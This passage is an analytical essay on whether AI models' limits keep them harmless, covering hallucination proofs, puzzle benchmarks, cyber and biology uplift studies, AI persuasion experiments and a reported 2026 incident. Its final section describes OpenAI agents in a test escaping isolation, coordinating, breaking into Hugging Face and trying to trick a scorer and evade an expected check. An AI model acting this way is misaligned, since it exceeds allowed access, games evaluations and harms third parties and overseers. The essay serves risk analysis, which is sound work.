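If every limit disappeared this fast, the second premise would nearly always be false. But models have made up facts since the first chatbots, and they still do. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

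Training a model to reason better can make this problem worse. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested whether models make up the use of a tool when they have no tools or only an irrelevant one. Alibaba's Qwen3 models did this more often with their optional "thinking" mode on. Other models with enhanced reasoning also did worse than their plainer versions in every comparison. The Qwen3 models were fairly small and from 2025, so today's largest models may behave differently. Still, this is a clear case of a limit that grew while abilities improved.

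Language models have also remained unreliable and weak at open-ended work, as the November 2026 results from METR and the GDPx benchmark showed. They have improved much more slowly at this work than at mathematics and puzzles.

These lasting limits are not very reassuring, because they show that models often make mistakes and need checking, while the argument from weakness usually depends on a model being unable to do something at all. A model that succeeds at a third of long tasks is unreliable but still capable of completing them.

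### Does following instructions make a model harmless?

Some researchers claim to have found a limit that follows from how language models work. The debate over whether limits last began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. This worried people who study AI risk, because a dangerous ability might also appear suddenly.

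Sheng Lu, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, Iryna Gurevych and colleagues challenged this at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology, arguing that the apparent new abilities came mostly from in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this matters because Wei and colleagues stressed sudden jumps as models grow, while in-context learning can improve without any abrupt change.

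Lu's team ran more than 1,000 experiments with 18 models and 22 tasks. The largest models were the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team compared models trained to follow instructions with versions that were not, and tried tasks with and without worked examples. Earlier researchers had thought that models "knew" about social situations because they could answer questions about them. Lu's team attributed this to the models getting better at following instructions. They found no sign that reasoning abilities suddenly emerged with size. In-context learning, memorised facts and skill with language could explain both the models' successes and their failures.

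The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went much further. It announced that language models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and that developers could keep deploying them without safety concerns, although people could still misuse them. Tayyar Madabushi explains his reasoning in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He argues that a model that learns from examples needs clear and explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. He infers that models lack autonomy and cannot develop dangerous skills by themselves, so they do not threaten humanity's existence. A completely different technology might, but he sees no sign that one is coming.

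This argument depends on the models of its time. A month after the press release, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The university had forecast that models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. Two years later a model solved nearly every problem in a set of research-level mathematics, which is hard to describe as anything but complex reasoning, whatever process produces it. The forecast was about growth alone, and it may be right about that, since much of the gain came from a new kind of training. But the conclusion about safety needed the much stronger claim that no method would give language models these skills.

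The argument also assumes that nobody supplies the instructions. An agent's harness supplies them automatically by telling the model its goal, its tools and the result of its last action. A stronger model can write instructions for a weaker one, as in the experiments in AI4AI at Test-Time. A person with bad intentions can also write them. Tayyar Madabushi accepts that people will misuse models, and says the danger AI-written propaganda poses to democracy is hard to overstate. But he treats misuse as fake news and fraud, and doesn't explain why a person who wanted to kill millions couldn't provide the clear instructions the model needs.

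So even if Lu's team is entirely right about where a model's abilities come from, we still don't know how much harm those abilities could do. Someone who learns to pick locks from a manual can open the same doors as someone who worked it out alone. In-context learning might even add to the danger, because it lets a model learn a skill from a document that wasn't in its training data.

Gurevych, who led the research, made a more careful claim than the headline. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the claimed emergence of complex thinking skills. Tayyar Madabushi's advice that people state exactly what they want is also still fairly sound, since models still do best on well-specified work.

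### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that even reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 disks need 255, and 20 disks need more than a million.

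The models solved small puzzles but failed on larger ones. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but models began to fail at around 8. Reasoning models could handle larger puzzles than ordinary ones before their accuracy dropped to nearly zero, and close to that point they began using fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. They made no claim about safety, and they warned that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning.

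The study attracted wide press coverage and a quick rebuttal. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in one of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers had tested those sizes and scored every attempt as a failure.

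Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting their answers short because the full list of moves was so long. One had written that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all their answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. He also conceded that, at about 10 tokens a move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room to list the solution for 12 disks, yet most models collapsed before 9. He thought they were stopping too early because they misjudged their own limits.

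Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both criticisms with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, although it struggled with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three. For the Tower of Hanoi, they avoided long answers by asking for a few moves at a time, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth. So the River Crossing collapse was largely due to an error in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi collapse was at least partly a real failure of the model.

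Five months after Apple's paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning and that OpenAI had released two months before Apple's study. For each move, their software gave the model the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more often wrong.

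Voting can make a long run much more reliable. A model that gets one step in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 mistakes over a million steps, so it has practically no chance of a perfect run. Suppose instead that voting on each step continues until one answer is three votes ahead. If *p* is the chance that a single vote is right, the wrong answer wins with a probability of 1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^3). For *p* = 0.999 that is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in the whole run is roughly 0.1%.

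This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, which was not quite true. On some steps the model tended to repeat the same error, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away suspicious answers reduced the problem.

The method also needs someone to split the task into small steps, and on each step the right answer has to be the one the model gives most often. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and left open how well a model could find one. Few real projects divide up so neatly, and a short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Still, GPT-4.1 mini didn't improve between June and November 2025, and better software around it was enough to remove a failure that the press had treated as a limit of the technology. People who rely on the second premise have to assume that nobody will build such software or train a better model.

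### Proofs that errors are inevitable

A mathematical proof would be a better reason than any experiment to expect a limit to last, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers such a proof. It considers a rule that gives exactly one correct answer to every question, and whose answers a computer could in principle work out. A model hallucinates, in the paper's sense, if it still gives a different answer to some question however much it has trained on examples of the rule.

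Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. They list all the models that a computer could generate, including each model at every stage of its training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. This rule is definite, and every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong under it. A second construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that no language model can be a general problem solver that never hallucinates.

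The proof is sound, but it has very little bearing on safety. It concerns a rule constructed to contradict the models, which isn't a question anyone wants answered. It doesn't show that a model will fail at any particular task, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. It also applies to every model that is a computer program, whatever its design or training data, so a vastly superhuman language model couldn't avoid hallucination either. Because harmless and dangerous systems share this limit, it can't be what makes a system harmless. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a related objection in its title, since an unavoidable error may still be too rare to matter.

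Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, have a more practical theorem. They connect writing true statements with the easier job of judging whether a statement is valid. A model that often can't tell valid statements from errors will also produce errors, and roughly speaking at twice the rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging validity) − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors, so the ratio is tiny for something like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with its training data, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is normally small after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Their result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20%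 of birthdays wrong. This would be true even if the text contained no mistakes.

The bound allows for a model that avoids these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Developers try to reduce made-up answers in later training, but Kalai and colleagues think they persist because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to score this way.

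Much of language models' tendency to make things up may come from how people train and test them. If so, developers could reduce it a good deal. That would help patients and lawyers, but it would also remove a protection that some optimists count on, since a criminal would benefit as much as anyone from a model that admits when it doesn't know.

### A sceptic revises his view

Noah Smith's 2023 essay relied partly on the claim that language models only talk, and only when a person prompts them. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in early 2026, Smith explained why he had become much more worried about a catastrophe.

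He still thinks he was probably right about the models of early 2023. He believes he would have been right in general if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", because the limit he described applied to chatbots, which are only one way of using a language model. He missed that computer code is also a language, and an easier one to learn, because a computer can check whether code works. Once models could write and run programs by themselves, they could do far more than talk.

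Smith still thinks that an army of robots is a distant danger, because robotics is rudimentary and for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. He also thinks that models need a longer memory before they could survive without humans, and that a superintelligence would probably prefer to live in peace with us. His greatest fear now is that a terrorist could use AI to design viruses and to break into automated laboratories to make them. He doesn't know whether that is possible, but in 2023 he dismissed the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons altogether.

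Smith is useful evidence about the second premise because he had explained in advance exactly which missing abilities made the models safe, and models gained one of the most important in less than three years. His change of mind proves nothing about viruses, though, and he admitted that he was gloomy that month partly because his rabbit had been ill.

### Will progress stall?

Past AI progress doesn't guarantee more, and serious people expect it to slow. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. LeCun goes further and regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence.

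For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as AI that is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

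At the other extreme, Paul Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance of disaster within six months. Disagreement on this scale is a reason to distrust any safety argument that depends on one particular date. The institute warned in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its definition of general intelligence is also demanding, and a model could become capable of great damage long before it outperformed top professionals in every office job. So even if the 2050 forecast is right, today's limits may not last until then.

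People who think a missing ability keeps us safe can estimate how long that protection would last. Suppose some harm requires a model to complete tasks ten times as long as it can manage now. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, so at the pace Faisal relays, one doubling every 3.6 months, the protection would last about a year. If the doubling time stretched to a year, it would last a little over three years.

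The same calculation applies to the 33-fold gap that Naam found between other writers' estimates and OpenAI's own figures. That is about five doublings, which would take about 18 months at the current pace. Agents may improve more slowly on messy work than on the tidy tasks that METR measures, and OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much more slowly. By September 2026 its agents did better on research tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in about six months. However, OpenAI's researchers choose the agents' tasks, and they may have become better at choosing ones that would work.

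## How can a model that often fails still help someone cause serious harm?

People who argue that models are too weak to be dangerous also have to assume that serious harm requires the abilities models lack. This is often untrue when someone deliberately uses a model to hurt others. An attacker who can try many times may need only one success, so a model that usually fails can still be good enough. The attacker can also supply some of the judgment or planning that the model lacks. The reasoning about accidents is different because they involve no attacker.

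### Why danger needs less reliability than a job does

John Burn-Murdoch discussed the risks of unreliable AI in a *Financial Times* column he wrote with Sarah O'Connor on 2 July 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he argued that AI could pose a large-scale danger if it had a reasonable chance, perhaps one in two, of succeeding at the kind of software task that lets people break into computer systems. He argued that to replace human workers, it would have to succeed close to 100% of the time on much messier work, which includes dealing with people and the physical world.

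A model can be too unreliable for a business but reliable enough for a criminal, because failures can do more harm to the business. If a model gets 5% of a company's invoices wrong, the company has to find and correct them, and it may lose customers. A thief whose model fails in 95 of 100 attempts to steal money keeps whatever the other five brought in and may lose nothing on the rest.

This doesn't make every harmful task easier than every useful one. A programmer can get a lot of use from a model that is right half the time, because she can run the code and throw away what doesn't work. Noah Smith's imaginary terrorist can't do the same, because he blows himself up following a recipe the model made up. Burn-Murdoch's point applies when the attacker loses little by failing, isn't punished for it, and can see which attempt has worked. It is weaker if any of these conditions is missing.

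Attackers may also prefer a model that is worse than a skilled person. Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) argues that speed, scale, scope and sophistication can make up for lower accuracy. The essay is about ordinary uses of AI, but a fraudster who wants to write to 10,000 people has the same reason to choose a fast, mediocre model over a better but slower human writer.

### How repeated attempts add up

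Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a computer system, and an attacker lets it try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the attacker has about a 97% chance of getting in. With Burn-Murdoch's one-in-two chance of success, five attempts give about the same result.

That result depends on the conditions. In every column of this table the model succeeds 30% of the time on its first attempt:

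| Attempts on one target | Failures cost nothing | One failure in ten ends the attack | Half of failures end the attack | 60% of targets are beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 61% | 44% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 46% | 40% |

The last column shows correlated failures. The model always fails against 60% of targets and succeeds on 75% of attempts against the rest, so its overall success rate is again 30%. An attacker who keeps trying the same target soon finds out which kind it is, but the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target never exceeds 40%, however many attempts they make.

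Correlated failures protect a particular target much better than they protect targets in general. If the attacker tries ten different targets once each, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is back to 97%. The model may therefore be useless to a spy who needs one ministry's files but very useful to a thief who will rob any company. If all ten companies run the same well-maintained software, though, the model may fail against all of them for the same reason.

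The risk of getting caught matters most for weak models. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the chance that a failure ends the attack, an attacker who never gives up succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*). When one failure in ten ends the attack, the attacker has an 81% chance of eventually succeeding with a model that works on 30% of attempts, but only a 24% chance with one that works on 3%. If failures never end the attack, even the weaker model gives the attacker a 95% chance of success within 100 attempts. So a model's unreliability protects people far more when someone is watching for failed attacks.

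Checking and retrying each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Errors add up, so a model that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time completes all twenty only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the attacker can check each step and try it up to three times, the model fails a given step only once in 8,000 cases (0.05^3), and the whole attack succeeds more than 99% of the time. Running the whole attack three times without checks along the way gives only a 74% chance that at least one run succeeds.

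Checking after every step works only if a failure is visible and doesn't ruin the earlier steps. If the model can't do one of the twenty steps at all, retrying won't help, but a person may be able to do that step.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

To test whether models can complete a long attack by themselves, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

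A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The success rate on The Last Ones rose from 30% in April to 60% in May, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish those rates reliably, so luck may explain the rise. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. Small gains on each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require getting each step right about 96% of the time, and a 60% chance would require about 98%.

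A 30% success rate would be unacceptable in an employee, but it can be enough for an attacker who can retry. At that rate, an attacker who could run Mythos Preview four times on The Last Ones would have about a 76% chance of finishing at least once. This simple calculation is reasonable here because we know the model can complete this target.

The simulation meets Burn-Murdoch's conditions partly because of how AISI built it. Nobody defends the network, setting off alerts has no consequences for the model, and the model starts with network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has given it network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Against a real security team, an attacker's situation would be closer to the columns of the table where failures end the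 attack. Defenders can also run models against their own systems first, and AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws this way.

AI companies can also punish failed attempts by closing the accounts of people who misuse their models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. But nobody can ban someone from using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to AISI, an open-weight model tested recently was four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, while those released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. If the shorter lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026.

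So far, these abilities have not led to a catastrophe. In Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't cause a cyber catastrophe. This is good evidence that releasing a model able to finish AISI's simulated attack is not enough to cause one, at least within months. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary theft and extortion, which can increase without amounting to a catastrophe.

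The history of hacking also suggests caution about large claims. Ciaran Martin (2025), an Oxford professor who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls years of warnings about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". He notes that in 2017, one North Korean and one Russian operation caused more than $10 billion of damage within six weeks and disrupted critical services around the world. He doesn't consider even that catastrophic, and official statistics in most developed countries record no deaths from cyberattacks. So a model that makes hacking much easier could cause very serious economic harm without killing many people. Being able to try repeatedly doesn't show whether it could also enable kinds of attack that skilled hackers have never managed.

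### Spies who could tolerate mistakes

Attackers have used a model for cyber espionage despite its errors. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of Claude Code and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

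Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. The model sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secret information that was in fact public. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The model's errors slowed this campaign but did not stop it. An invented password fails as soon as someone uses it, so the attackers could easily catch that mistake. A false claim about secret documents takes longer to check, because someone has to read the documents and find out what is already public. Most of the break-ins also failed. That would be a poor record for a product, but it was apparently acceptable to spies who gained something from the few that worked.

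The campaign also shows why a model's poor judgment doesn't protect people if the attacker has good judgment. Models struggle with long projects that need many decisions, but here people made the most important decisions and left the work in between to the model.

The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they already had. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure uplift. A state-sponsored group probably has skilled hackers who could have attacked some of these organisations without AI, so the model may mainly have helped them work faster and attack more targets at once. The report is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check how much of the work the model did or how important the human decisions were.

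AI may help people more when they have less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

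Anthropic concluded from its study of the 832 banned accounts that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate the work, and no longer in technical skill. The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection. But if the conclusion is right, the scarce ability in hacking is now organising a model's work, which criminals can learn without becoming expert programmers.

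### Persuading people without getting the facts right

Making things up is perhaps the best-known weakness of language models, and it would protect us from AI persuasion if people noticed the false claims and stopped listening. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared models with several kinds of human persuader. In the experiments on political opinion, people typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI.

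The strongest human opponents the AI faced were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

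The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they deliver. They replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. With those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The total number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the claims was inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Smith had expected a chatbot's first bad suggestions to put everyone on guard. He meant suggestions to do terrible things, which people may well notice more readily than false statistics, but the experiments give little reason to expect people to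 notice the statistics.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence, compared with a neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a scammer would find it much harder to hold a stranger's attention for 14 minutes.

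How much the fading matters depends on the harm. A political campaign needs opinions to last until voting day, so it would have to reach people shortly beforehand or many times. A fraudster needs a victim to act only once, and a victim who changes her mind a month later has still lost her money. But £1 for a well-known charity is very different from a person's savings, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that results may differ when more is at stake. The experiments show that inventing facts doesn't prevent a model from persuading people. They provide much weaker evidence about how many people it could defraud, and none about whether persuasion could cause a catastrophe.

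### Novices in a biology laboratory

A biology laboratory has few of the conditions that help a hacker. Failed experiments use up materials and often days of work, and it can be hard to tell whether an experiment worked or which step went wrong. Someone also has to do the work by hand. If the weaknesses of language models protect us from deliberate harm anywhere, this is a likely place. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial.

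For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave each participant access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

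The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The group with models did slightly worse, but chance could explain the difference.

Models do much better on written questions. AISI reports that people with PhDs in biology average 40–50% on its private test of biological knowledge, that a model first beat them in 2024, and that leading models now score far higher. But in the trial, models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and other materials, and novices had trouble getting accurate help. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a better question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching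 someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

The model's limits did seem to protect against harm here. As the arithmetic predicts, a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one gains little from asking ten times.

### What the laboratory trial does not rule out

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

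Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that models made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the easiest of the three central tasks, growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with models finished about six days sooner. These results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, though an analysis designed after the fact deserves less weight than the main result.

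The models are also old. Most came out before July 2025, and GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day of the trial. Participants had just four hours of training in how to use a model, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, although looking at cells is part of the work. A person who spent months learning to use a better model, or who had software that automates some of the laboratory work, might do much better. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

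In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers provided the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants do them separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together without anyone noticing. The trial may therefore overstate how often novices would succeed overall, even if it understates how much models can help.

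Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a more worrying result. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. This doesn't contradict the trial, since writing a workable plan takes different skills from carrying it out. Together, the results suggest that current models remove part of the difficulty, but that much of the protection comes from the skill and patience lab work still requires. The trial didn't include people who already have those skills or work with someone who does, and they could gain more than the novices did.

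Whether a modest uplift matters depends on the size of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups around the world each had a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 18%. If a model made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 25%, and if it made each group 2.6 times as likely, it would rise to 41%. An increase like that would be tolerable if the harm were a spoiled batch of cells, but not if it were a pandemic.

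Models might also increase the number of people who try. In the trial, a larger share of participants with access to models started the tasks than of those without, though the researchers had given everyone the same objectives. According to WDBO, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes unnamed people who tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Their attempts show that some people will seek such help from a model, but not whether they could have succeeded.

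A larger trial could settle some of this. If success rates stayed as low as they were, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in this one, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13%. It would also have to use newer models and people who had learned to work with them. Until someone runs it, the existing trial supports only the claim that, in the summer of 2025, access to the best models did not turn beginners into people who could reliably complete the work in eight weeks. This is reassuring about a lone amateur at that time, but it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

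## Are limited AI agents harmless when they act on their own?

A criminal who uses an unreliable model can supply the judgment it lacks. An agent acting on its own gets no such help, but it can still do serious damage. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. The agents made many mistakes. Investigators have described those mistakes in enough detail to explain why they didn't prevent the harm.

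### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company reported, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had got into some of the computers that run its live service. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI agents.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products, to see the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without free access to the internet.

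Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

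According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details exposed online to store files at another company, and broke into a third party's application on a cloud service. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. This was a serious security breach at several organisations, but the reports mention no injuries and it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

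The two investigations reached somewhat different conclusions about what the agents were after. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The system found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The disagreement matters little here, since most of the agents had both aims. Neither investigation concluded that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

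METR's findings warrant some caution. The records were so long that its staff left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says it flagged every cut that mattered to its conclusions.

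### What the agents got wrong

The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without doing the work. They held back from submitting these answers because a research paper about ExploitGym had led them to think that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly. METR judged what the agents believed from the reasoning that such models write out before they act. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on 9 July and left Hugging Face alone. Instead they spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to do it.

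The agents made many other errors. One that directed hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's computers might help run the programs it had to attack, and METR could not find a good reason for this. Another confidently predicted the wrong time for the next restart of the agents' systems. Agents overwrote one another's work. One asked the group for objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and treated the silence as permission. According to Fortune, most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the intrusion failed.

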